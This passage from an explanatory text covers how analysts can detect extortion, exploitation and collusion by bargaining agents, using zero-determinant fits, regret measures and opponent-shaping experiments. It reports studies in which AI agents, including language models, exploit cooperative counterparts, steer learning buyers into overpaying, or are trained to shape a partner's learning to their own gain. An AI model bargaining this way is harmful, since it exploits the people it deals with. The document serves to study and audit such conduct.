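The ratio of gains cannot replace the fitting, because any lopsided result has a ratio. The $90 desk sale split the gains 50 to 10, a ratio of 5, in all four histories. Alternator would gain six times as much as a counterpart that always cooperated, although it ignores its counterpart's moves. Extortion requires X to respond to Y in a way that makes giving in worthwhile, and the four conditional rates measure that response.

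### Reading χ together with the error

The same formula, applied to the exact rates of some well-known strategies, shows why neither number is enough alone:

| Strategy | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | χ | SSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 1.24 |
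| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 16.00 | 1.24 |
| Alternator | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 3.86 | 1.53 |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Its χ of 16 would suggest strong extortion, but the fit is too poor to support that conclusion. Always defecting has an SSE nearly as low as an extortioner's, but its χ is negative, and it gives a counterpart no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat fits perfectly and enforces equal gains. Only Extort-2 has both a χ above 1 and a low SSE.

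Analysts should use the condition in the journal version of the paper, −β ÷ α > 1. The 2019 preprint by Knight, Harper and colleagues gives the condition as −β < α, which appears to be reversed. The 20-turn record would fail the preprint's condition, since 0.155 is not less than 0.08. Reversing the inequality to −β > α would not be safe either, because a player who always defects would then count as an extortioner, with α at −0.106 and −β at 0.306.

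Knight and colleagues say that suspicion should depend on a threshold for SSE but do not propose a number. An analyst can set the threshold by running the test on programs whose strategies are known. The analyst can also do a quick check that needs no fitting. A strictly extortionate player never cooperates after mutual defection, and its cooperation rates after CD and DC add up to less than 1. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove extortion, since a player who always defects also meets them.

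With long logs, the estimates are very accurate. Knight and colleagues repeated each 2,000-turn match 60 times. They measured χ at 1.998 for Extort-2, which is designed to enforce 2, and at 3.9998 for a version designed to enforce 4.

### Extortion in a tournament of 204 strategies

Knight and colleagues then applied the test to a tournament among 204 strategies. A "win" in their results means outscoring the counterpart in a match, while the ranking depends on average points:

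| Rank | Strategy | Points per turn | Matches won | Mutual defection | Median χ | Mean SSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 2.944 | 23% | 9% | 0.06 | 1.057 |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.638 | 0% | 16% | 0.06 | 0.773 |
| 179 | Alternator | 1.945 | 39% | 26% | 3.86 | 1.332 |
| 200 | Extort-2 | 1.821 | 85% | 65% | 2.01 | 0.019 |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.808 | 93% | 80% | −2.89 | 0.059 |

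Extort-2 won 85% of its matches but finished 200th. It never cooperates after mutual defection, so both players can get stuck at 1 point a turn if its counterpart stops cooperating, as happens when two extortioners play each other.

The top-ranked strategies cooperated with one another but came close to extortion against many low-ranking strategies. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had trained strategies of this kind to perform well against more than 170 opponents. Learning to score highly was enough to make the strategies extort where it raised their scores, so the researchers did not have to program extortion.

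Taken alone, the winner's mean SSE of 1.057 shows no sign of extortion. Analysts have to run the test separately for each pair of players, because a seller's agent that treats most of its customers well may still be extorting the weakest ones.

Extort-2's low rank also doesn't show that extortion will be rare in markets. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them, so a strategy's rank depends heavily on which others are playing. In evolutionary models, extortion's success also depends on the population. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortion fares poorly in large evolving populations, where generous strategies replace it. But *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's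 Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that it does significantly better when the two players come from separate populations. Buyers' agents and sellers' agents may be separate in this sense, because a seller's agent that extorts buyers need never play against another like itself.

### Logs that hide extortion

The test needs examples of X's behaviour after all four outcomes, which some matches do not contain. For example, Extort-2 can fully exploit a player who always cooperates, but CD and DD then never occur. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the player's overall cooperation rate, which in this match would be 75%. The rates become (8/9, 3/4, 1/3, 3/4), and the fit gives χ = 1.22 with an SSE of 0.58. The test therefore shows little sign of extortion, even though Extort-2 is a textbook extortioner, because its opponent never defected.

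The same gap distorts the results for tit-for-tat. Its exact rates give an SSE of zero, but its mean SSE in the tournament was 0.773. When tit-for-tat meets another cooperative strategy, both cooperate throughout, so the log contains only CC. Filling in a cooperation rate of 100% after the other three outcomes makes tit-for-tat indistinguishable from a player who always cooperates. Because tit-for-tat never changes its rule, some of the variation in SSE between counterparts must come from these gaps, although Knight and colleagues interpret such variation as a sign of adaptability.

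One suggestion is to measure strategies in a noisier environment. For an AI agent, the analyst could replay the game with a counterpart that occasionally defects and count how the suspected agent responds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses a related design, in which language models play against fixed strategies so that the counterpart's adaptation cannot confuse the comparison. Replay requires access to the agent, which an analyst working for the other side will often lack.

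Short logs are the other common problem. In the 20-turn record, the rate after CC rests on two observations and the rate after DC on eight, but the fit weights them equally. If Extort-2 had defected on turn 14 and every other move had stayed the same, the rate after CC would have fallen from 2/2 to 1/2, and the estimate of χ would have risen from 1.94 to 9.9. The SSE would have fallen from 0.043 to 0.033, so a small SSE does not show that the estimate of χ is accurate.

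Chance can also produce this pattern. Extort-2 cooperated on 7 of the 20 turns, and a player who cooperated at random at that rate (35%) would defect after all four cases of mutual defection about 18% of the time. Knight and colleagues could tell after about ten turns that the winner of their tournament was not a zero-determinant strategy, and they could also identify an extortioner early on. But they averaged over many repetitions, and they warn that some strategies may take many interactions to recognise. An analyst with one short match should resample it, or simulate matches of the same length, and report a range for χ.

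Finally, the method treats X's four probabilities as fixed. If X extorts for 100 rounds and then relents, the pooled rates describe neither period. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies against which an extortioner maximising its own payoff ends up offering a fair split. χ should fall over time in such a match, so separate estimates for early and late rounds would be more informative than one for the whole log.

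### Extortion of people

People often resist extortion, which makes them harder to exploit but leaves a more useful record of moves. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The payoffs were the familiar ones, with each point worth 10 euro cents. Two programs were extortionate, with χ of 1.5 and 3. The other two were generous: they encouraged cooperation but let the human earn at least as much as the program. Nobody told the students how long the game would last or that they were playing a computer.

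The extortioners outscored the people they played but earned less than the generous programs. The stronger extortioner made about 19 cents a round, compared with nearly 24 for the stronger generous program. People cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs. During the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner refused to cooperate at all. A person who cut cooperation by 10% against the stronger extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9.

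Most of these students did not behave like naive learners, at least within 60 rounds. More than half said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning could also explain their behaviour, but people learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. Hilbe and colleagues add that the unfairness was hard to spot because it lay in the mixture of selfish and cooperative moves over time. The payoffs were still reasonably close to the line that theory predicts, so even 60 rounds can reveal an enforced ratio if the counterpart's behaviour varies enough.

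Other experiments show that resistance is not universal. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite ranking, with extortion ahead of generosity. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some people extorted others without a program directing them. In one treatment, the researchers classified 13 of the 29 players in the more powerful role as extortionate. These 13 earned 27.1 cents and their counterparts earned 16.1, while the other 16 players in the powerful role earned 22.1. Part of the gap between the extortionate players and their counterparts follows from the classification, which selected players who cooperated less than their counterparts. An analyst who labels agents from their moves should likewise avoid treating the resulting inequality as independent evidence of extortion.

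### Classifying the play of language models

A classifier can compare an agent's moves with several known strategies instead of measuring their distance to extortion. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of classifier to recognise strategies from the moves in artificial matches. The players in these matches always cooperated, always defected, or used tit-for-tat or win-stay-lose-shift, and some erred 5% of the time. The researchers then applied the best classifier to prisoner's dilemmas played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and set aside low-confidence predictions for further analysis.

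None of the four classes is extortion. Of the four, tit-for-tat has the rates closest to Extort-2's, so a classifier could well label an extortioner as tit-for-tat, which enforces equal gains. An obvious remedy would be to add artificial matches with various values of χ to the training data. The least-squares test could also be run on the same logs without adjustment, because the basic payoffs of 10, 6, 2 and 0 are double the usual ones, and doubling every payoff leaves both χ and SSE unchanged.

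Short matches are a more serious obstacle. Ten rounds give only nine transitions to divide among four outcomes, and Huynh and colleagues found that the models drifted towards defection near the end. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 rounds, which is better but still only a twentieth as many as in Knight and colleagues' matches.

Pooling many short matches would help only if the agent followed the same rule in all of them. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which tested five commercial models at ten payoff scales and in five languages, gives reason to doubt that they do. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no strategic difference, but it substantially changed how often the models cooperated, often raising the rate for some models and lowering it for others. The effect also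 depended on the language of the prompt. A model's cooperation rate in a game for cents may therefore poorly predict its behaviour in a game for hundreds of dollars, so an analyst should pool only matches with similar stakes and instructions.

Models differ in ways that last across matches. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) ran evolutionary tournaments between language models and classic strategies, and found that Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models remained cooperative even when it hurt them. But exploiting a cooperative opponent is not necessarily extortion. A model that defects whenever it can do so without being punished may give its counterpart no incentive to keep cooperating. To tell the difference, the analyst would need to see whether the model rewards cooperation after a disagreement, and by how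 much. The nearly 32,000 written explanations that the paper collected could help explain a pattern in the moves, but the test doesn't use them.

### Applying the test to a negotiation

To use the method on the trained buyer, an analyst would have to reduce each of the 31 deals to a pair of moves. The seller might "cooperate" by closing at once and "defect" by stalling, while the buyer cooperates by offering more than last time. That gives only 30 transitions. This coding also treats a rise of $1 and a rise of $10 as the same move, although they are worth very different amounts to the seller. The test assumes fixed payoffs, but here they change as the price climbs. The two sides also don't move simultaneously, since the seller sees each offer before deciding whether to stall.

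Miyagawa and colleagues list work that extends zero-determinant strategies to alternating moves, continuous choices, more than two players and errors of observation. The theory therefore applies well beyond two-move games, but Knight and colleagues' formula for χ and SSE does not apply to these other cases unchanged.

The counting step is still useful. The desk buyer's analyst can group the offers by how much they exceed the previous price and record how often, and for how long, the seller stalled after the offers in each group. If the seller stalled after 12 of the 14 offers that did not exceed the previous price and after 1 of the 16 that exceeded it, the buyer's agent had a strong incentive to keep raising its offers.

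## Game theory: exploitability and regret as measures

The seller's stalling gave the trained buyer's agent a reason to raise its offers, but counting the stalls doesn't measure that agent's exploitability or regret. In game theory, exploitability is the most an agent can lose to a counterpart built to take advantage of it, and regret is how much better the agent could have done. Both have exact formulas, but researchers developed them for other purposes, and either can mislead an analyst who uses it to judge a deal.

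### Exploitability and the best response

A best response to an agent is the strategy that earns the most against it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it gives a simple measure:

exploitability = value of the game to the agent − agent's payoff against a best response

The value of a game is the average payoff that a perfect player can guarantee. Suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round and chooses rock half the time, paper a quarter and scissors a quarter. A counterpart who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, so it gains an average of 25 cents a round. The game's value is zero, so the agent's exploitability is 25 cents a round. An agent that mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of zero.

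The measure works well in zero-sum games for two reasons. Each game has a single value, so the baseline is not in dispute. The counterpart's best response is also the one that harms the agent most, so the counterpart's gain equals the agent's loss.

Neither reason holds when both sides can gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, the best responses to four familiar strategies give these long-run scores:

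| Agent | A best response to it | Counterpart's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 5 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Extort-2 | Always cooperate | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

A counterpart that always defects against tit-for-tat scores about 1 point a round and could score 3 by cooperating, so the best-response gap is 2 points a round. Tit-for-tat also gains 2 points when its counterpart switches to cooperating, so the gap does not indicate a weakness in tit-for-tat, as it would in a zero-sum game. Against Extort-2, the gap is 1.25 points, and Extort-2 gains 2.5 when its counterpart makes the same switch.

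It is more informative to report what a self-interested counterpart could earn against the agent, and what the agent would have left, than to report the agent's worst-case payoff against any counterpart. The worst-case payoff doesn't help much in bargaining, because every counterpart can walk away, and an agent that needs a deal then gets nothing however well it bargains. The worst case may also come from a counterpart that gives up its own profit to hurt the agent, which isn't exploitation in the usual sense.

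Exploitability is also a property of the agent itself, so an agent can be exploitable without having been exploited. Two players who always cooperate are both maximally exploitable in this game, yet each earns 3 points a round when they play each other. The inept desk buyer's agent was exploitable too, whether or not the seller was responding to its weakness.

The buyer's analyst can measure exploitability without the seller's help by running the buyer's agent against sellers built to beat it. The result is only a lower bound, since a better adversary might take more. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* combines such adversaries with auctions, markets and public goods games in which the equilibrium can be calculated exactly. The language models conceded too much and were swayed by anchoring and pressure. Their distance from equilibrium is weaker evidence of exploitability. In a standard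 public goods game, for example, the equilibrium is for everyone to contribute nothing, but the models all end up richer if they all contribute.

### External and policy regret

Exploitability requires access to the agent, whereas an analyst can calculate one kind of regret from the log and the payoffs alone. External regret compares what a player earned with what its best single action would have earned, with the counterpart's recorded moves held constant:

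external regret = best total from one fixed action − actual total

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) distinguishes the regret of one recorded history from an algorithm's expected regret. An evaluator can compute only the first from a log. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A single log cannot prove that an agent has this property.

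Extort-2 is an extortionate strategy that gains two points for each point its counterpart gains. Against a player who always cooperates, it cooperates in 75% of rounds, so the player averages 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points a round. Always defecting against those same moves would have earned 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4 points a round, so the player's external regret is 1.75 points a round.

But Extort-2 would not have made those moves against a defector. It never cooperates after mutual defection, so the two would soon have been stuck at 1 point each. Policy regret accounts for this response. Cooperating therefore earned 1.25 points more than always defecting would have. No strategy earns more than 2.25 against Extort-2, so the player's policy regret is zero.

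| Comparison for the player who earned 2.25 | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, Extort-2's moves held constant | 4 | 1.75 worse off |
| Always defect, Extort-2 responds | 1 | 1.25 better off |
| Best possible strategy against Extort-2 | 2.25 | No loss |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 0.75 worse off |

Only the last comparison varies the extortioner's conduct, and only it matches the complaint. Both kinds of regret measure how well a player chose rather than how its counterpart treated it.

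External regret can even rank the cases in the wrong order. Two players who always cooperate each have an external regret of 5 − 3 = 2 per round, which is more than Extort-2's victim has, while two players who always defect have none. A no-regret learner would escape extortion in this game, but only because defecting earns more against any fixed move. It would eventually defect almost all the time and earn about 1 point per round.

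*Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) finds a similar conflict in a market where a seller can charge buyers different prices based on what they reveal. A seller that always does this has no regret. But because buyers respond, any no-regret seller earns strictly less in the long run than it could at best.

Policy regret seems the better measure, but it requires knowing how the counterpart would have responded to other strategies. The log of the match with Extort-2 doesn't show this, because the player never defected. If the analyst uses Extort-2's overall cooperation rate as an estimate, as Knight and colleagues do, always defecting appears to earn 4 instead of 1, and the estimated policy regret is 1.75 instead of zero.

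External regret is even harder to interpret in negotiation. If the seller's recorded move was "accept", holding it constant implies that the seller would have accepted $41 as readily as $90. The comparison makes more sense for posted prices or sealed bids, where each side commits before seeing the other's move.

### What a seller can take from a learning buyer

An agent with low regret can still be exploited, even though it did at least as well as any fixed action would have done. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed that a seller can take a lot from such an agent if it uses a "mean-based" algorithm. These naive learners almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. They include several standard learning algorithms, such as multiplicative weights and EXP3.

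In their main example, rescaled to dollars and 120 rounds, a buyer values an item at $25 in half the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. The buyer's agent keeps a separate record of payoffs for each value. A seller who always charges the same price can expect to earn at most $3,000, which a price of $25, $50 or $100 achieves.

Instead, the seller gives the item away for 60 rounds and then charges $100:

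- When the value is $100, the agent buys throughout, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When the value is $50, each free item adds $50 to the record for buying and each later purchase subtracts $50. The total reaches zero only at the end, so the agent keeps buying.
- When the value is $25, each later purchase subtracts $75. The record reaches zero after round 80, and the agent stops.

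The seller earns $2,000 by selling in every round from 61 to 80, and another $2,000 by selling in about half of the remaining 40 rounds. The $4,000 total is a third more than the best fixed price would bring. Braverman and colleagues prove that a seller with a more elaborate menu of bids can take almost the item's entire average value, here $50 a round, when the number of rounds is large.

The agent's external regret is about zero at every value. On its $50 rounds, for example, it breaks even, as it would have by always buying or never buying. An analyst relying on external regret would therefore find nothing wrong with an agent that paid $100 for items worth $25.

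Whether the buyer lost anything overall is less obvious. The agent's total gain is $1,500, all from free items in the $100 rounds. A fixed price of $25 would have left the buyer with $3,000, a price of $50 with $1,500 and a price of $100 with nothing. The seller earns the same from all three, so there is no single fixed-price baseline. The seller's scheme used a weakness in the agent, but it cost the buyer nothing compared with the $50 price, because the extra revenue came from additional sales. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer can ever benefit from using an exploitable algorithm.

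The buyer's analyst can look for signs of this scheme in the log, namely a run of unusually good deals followed by purchases above the owner's limit. A rule against bidding above the limit would prevent those purchases but not all exploitation. In a second version of the example, bids of $50 win from the start, bids of $25 win only after round 40, and winners pay what they bid. On its $100 rounds, the agent keeps bidding $50 to the end, because the $25 bid takes that long to build up an equally good record. The seller earns $3,500. In this log, the analyst could look for $50 payments made long after $25 would have been enough.

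Braverman and colleagues argue that the buyer has trouble knowing when to stop overpaying, because it doesn't know the seller's plan and can't tell at first whether the expensive rounds are an anomaly. They also give a better algorithm, which has low regret compared with each fixed bid and with acting as if the buyer's value were lower. In rounds where the buyer's value is $50, acting as if it were $25 would mean stopping after round 80, for an expected gain of $500 instead of zero. Against a buyer who learns this way, the seller cannot earn appreciably more than by charging the best fixed price.

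### How low swap regret limits the counterpart

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) extended the analysis from auctions to general two-player games. Its benchmark for the strategic player, called the optimiser, is the Stackelberg value. This is the most the optimiser could earn in a single game by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a random mixture, and letting the learner choose its best response. Under mild assumptions, an optimiser can earn nearly this much per round against any no-regret learner. Against a mean-based learner with three or more actions, it can sometimes earn more.

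Their example has these payoffs, with the optimiser's listed first and 0.01 in place of a number that the proof makes very small:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. If the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid and the optimiser loses 2. If the optimiser plays Bottom less often, its average payoff is not positive, whatever the learner plays.

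Over 1,000 rounds, the optimiser can do much better by playing Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times. A learner that always picks the option with the best total so far settles on Left while the optimiser plays Top. After 500 rounds, Left would have earned the learner 5 points if played every round, Mid −500 and Right 0. Five rounds of Bottom wipe out Left's lead, so the learner switches to Right. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but its total needs all 500 remaining rounds to climb back to 0, so the learner stays on Right. The optimiser earns 2 points in each of about 495 rounds, an average of nearly 1 point a round over the whole game.

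The learner ends with about 0 points, and always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned about 0, so its external regret is again negligible. The mistake shows up in swap regret, which allows a different replacement for each action the learner used. The learner would have earned 495 more points by replacing every Right with Mid.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't earn appreciably more than the Stackelberg value from a learner with low swap regret. When the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, the optimiser's moves within each group average out to some mixture. In any group that makes up much of the match, low swap regret means that the learner's action was close to a best response to that mixture. The group therefore resembles one Stackelberg game, and the optimiser can't appreciably beat the Stackelberg value in it. The same limit applies to any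 no-regret learner that has only two actions or is playing a constant-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number.

This limit need not be fair. If a desk seller can commit to a price of $99, a buyer who values the desk at $100 must choose between gaining $1 and gaining nothing. The seller's Stackelberg value is then nearly the whole $60 surplus, and a buyer with no swap regret will pay $99 every time. Low swap regret protects a buyer from a seller who keeps changing the terms to exploit the buyer's memory, but not from one who commits to a high price.

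Deng and colleagues left open the separate problem of finding the optimiser's best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that this is computationally hard in general against mean-based learners. That hardness does little to protect buyers, since a seller can give things away and then raise the price without any difficult computation.

### Regret tests on price records

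Economists have proposed using swap regret, which they also call calibrated regret, to audit pricing algorithms for collusion. A seller that keeps charging $90 when $60 would earn more may be doing so because it expects its competitor to keep prices high too. If both sellers in a two-firm market have vanishing swap regret, average prices must approach the competitive level.

The test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) examines the seller's transcript instead of its code. A seller with low true regret should pass if its records are informative enough, and a seller fails with high probability if its "plausible" regret is at least twice the target. An auditor can't tell how many customers would have bought at $60 if the seller never charged a price near $60, so the paper considers how to modify a good algorithm to collect the missing data with little added time or regret. Hartline,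 Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, no longer require an algorithm to try every price. They judge a seller by the highest regret compatible with its data, so missing data makes the seller less likely to pass.

Hartline and colleagues also note that a seller can pass the audit by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. Suppose a seller's costs are $20 an item, and 40% of customers would buy at $90 and 80% at $60. The seller makes 0.4 × 70 = $28 per customer at the high price and could make 0.8 × 40 = $32 at the low one, so charging $90 produces a regret of $4. If its costs were $40, it would make $20 per customer at the high price and $16 at the low one, so charging $90 would produce no regret.

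The same problem would arise in the desk sale. Refusing $70 is sensible if the seller's minimum is $80, but looks like a mistake or a tactic if it is $40.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample to a view economists have often held, that prices stay high only if each seller expects punishment for undercutting or some seller fails to maximise profit. In the counterexample, one seller deploys a no-regret algorithm and a second seller then chooses its pricing policy in response.

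In a simplified version, a learning seller and its competitor have no costs and offer the same item to customers who will pay up to $100 and always buy from the cheaper seller. The competitor randomly charges $40 in 60% of rounds and $100 in 40%, regardless of what the learning seller does. The learning seller can charge $39 and win every sale, or charge $99 and win only when the competitor charges $100, which earns an average of $39.60 per round. It therefore learns to charge $99. The competitor earns an average of $24 per round, and customers pay an average of $63.60 for an item that competition should have made nearly free.

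No seller has made a threat, and the second seller couldn't carry one out because its policy doesn't respond to prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that similar results follow whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by setting random prices. They find numerically that prices can reach about 74% of the monopoly level.

An audit of the learning seller alone would find nothing, because that seller has almost no regret. An audit of both would flag the second seller, which steered the learner and the market, because its external regret is very high. With the learner's price held at $99, the second seller could have charged $98 and won every sale. In reality, the learner would soon have undercut a constant price of $98.

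The absence of threats in a log doesn't rule out exploitation by the counterpart, because a fixed schedule of prices can steer a learning agent without any objectionable messages. The audits' method can also be applied to AI agents, since it infers conduct from a transcript when a party's costs are unknown.

Their interpretation is harder to transfer to two-agent sales. The learning seller in this example earns more than the seller that steers it, while the customers bear the loss, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe the sellers' relationship as implicit cooperation rather than exploitation. A sale between two agents usually has no such third party, and the competitive price that serves as the baseline for collusion may not exist for a used desk. High regret is grounds for suspicion in a collusion audit, but in the buyer's own log it may mean that the buyer was exploited or simply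 that it bargains badly.

### Regret among language-model negotiators

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues applied these ideas in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, presented at a 2025 machine-learning workshop. They tested nine language-model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and simple hand-written strategies. The agents negotiated over how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The study treats the choice of agent as a move in a larger "meta-game", whose payoffs are the average results of each pairing.

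Regret has a slightly different meaning here, because it compares an agent with others its owner could have chosen. Suppose two flexible agents earn 5 points each, a rigid agent earns 8 against a flexible one, which earns 3, and two rigid agents fail to agree and earn nothing. If half the population is rigid and half flexible, both types average 4 points. No owner would gain by switching types, so this mix is an equilibrium of the meta-game. A third agent that earns 5 against flexible agents but only 1 against rigid ones would average 3, so its regret is 1. This measure is much like the average-agent baseline, but it also specifies whom the agents face.

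Smithline and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best combination of total value and fairness. They measured fairness partly by whether either side would have preferred the other's items. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Adding strategic advice to the prompts reduced obvious mistakes. These models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents, but an analyst could apply the same method to newer ones.

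A low score against Tough does not necessarily mean that an agent played badly. Accepting a poor split can be the best response to a counterpart that never concedes, just as cooperating is the best response to Extort-2. Tough's success also doesn't show that it adapted to a weakness, since it plays the same way against everyone.

The desk buyer's analyst could separate these possibilities by testing the agent against two sellers, one that never goes below $90 and one that opens at $90 but will accept $75 after a few refusals. If the agent pays $90 to both, it is overpaying the second seller by $15. If it pays the first $90 and the second $75, it doesn't have this weakness, and its $90 purchase in the original log was more likely due to the seller's firmness or the buyer's deadline.

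## Training experiments: agents that shape a learning partner

Testing the desk buyer's agent against two kinds of seller shows how it bargains now. But the trained buyer's agent behaved differently in the thirty-first deal than in the first, and the complaint is that the seller caused the change. Researchers can study this kind of change directly by training two agents together, once with one of them as a shaper and once with no shaper, and comparing what the other agent learns to do.

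### How a shaper learns

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent plays an episode, such as 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and then adjusts its parameters so that moves that paid well become more likely. Such an agent is a naive learner. A shaper follows a longer cycle:

1. The shaper and its partner play an episode.
2. The partner updates its parameters, and the shaper leaves its own unchanged.
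3. They play several more episodes, with the partner updating after each one.
4. The shaper updates once, to raise its total reward over the whole sequence.

A move that loses the shaper a point in the first episode can therefore increase its total score if the partner learns something from it that benefits the shaper later.

The idea dates from 2018, when Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). A LOLA agent calculates how its own behaviour will change its partner's next update, so it has to know the partner's learning rule and considers only the immediate effect. In 2022, Chris Lu and colleagues removed both restrictions with M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which rewards the shaper over many of the partner's updates.

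*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this second approach to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each answered with a single token such as C or D. The naive learner's prompt contained the rules and the last round's moves. The shaper's prompt also had a running tally of each combination of moves. Each sequence had five episodes of 20 rounds, and five games ran in parallel. After training, each pair played 100 more games. The researchers repeated the shaping experiments with five random seeds.

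### What the partner gained or lost

The experiments used four standard games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are the same as in the earlier examples, except that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.
- **Matching Pennies.** One player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they differ.
- **Chicken.** If both swerve, each gets 2. A player who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each loses 5.
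- **Stag Hunt.** Hunting stag together pays 4 each and hunting hare pays 1 each. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter 0.

In a fifth experiment, the researchers changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper received 6 for mutual cooperation, while the partner's payoffs stayed the same. The average scores per round were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Partner | Partner's change |
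|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | −1.02 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | +2.66 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's bonus | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | +1.86 |

The shaper's score of 3.96 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is higher than any extortionate strategy could obtain. Extortion in the strict sense leaves the victim with at least the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, which limits the extortioner to about 3.67 with these payoffs. The shaper's partner ended up well below 1 point because it cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected.

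Unlike Extort-2's victim, this partner would have done better by defecting. With these payoffs, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating whatever the other agent does, so the partner's external regret was about 1 point a round. One likely reason it didn't switch is that it hardly ever defected, so it had little evidence that defecting earns more. Garcia Segura and colleagues had a similar problem when they listed the moves in the opposite order in the prompt. Both agents began by cooperating almost all the time, and in some runs their behaviour didn't change until the researchers added a reward for trying both moves.

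The last two rows of the table show that shaping can help the partner, so it is not in itself exploitation. The partner had the same payoffs in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the shaper learned by the same method. Changing the shaper's objective raised the partner's score from 0.10 to 2.86. In Stag Hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, while pairs with a shaper consistently learned to hunt stag.

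An analyst therefore has to test separately whether the seller influenced the buyer's learning and whether that influence left the buyer worse off. The two-naive-learners baseline tests the second. For the trained buyer, the analyst could restore the buyer's agent to its state before the first deal and run it through 31 deals with a seller's agent that adapts but treats each deal separately. If the price in these runs usually ended near $72, the seller's conduct cost the buyer about $18 in the last deal, which closed at $90.

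A single baseline run can be misleading. In every Chicken run between naive learners, one player learned to go straight and earned about 3 points, while the other learned to swerve and earned about 1. Each player averaged 2 because each came out ahead in half of the ten runs. An analyst should therefore expect scores of about 3 and 1 in a single log even without shaping. The evidence of shaping was that the shaper got the higher score in every run.

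In the prisoner's dilemma, this baseline is also very low, because two naive learners end up in mutual defection. A shaper that took 3.5 points a round and left its partner 1.5 would appear to have helped its partner, although mutual cooperation would have given the partner twice as much. The no-deal baseline has the same problem.

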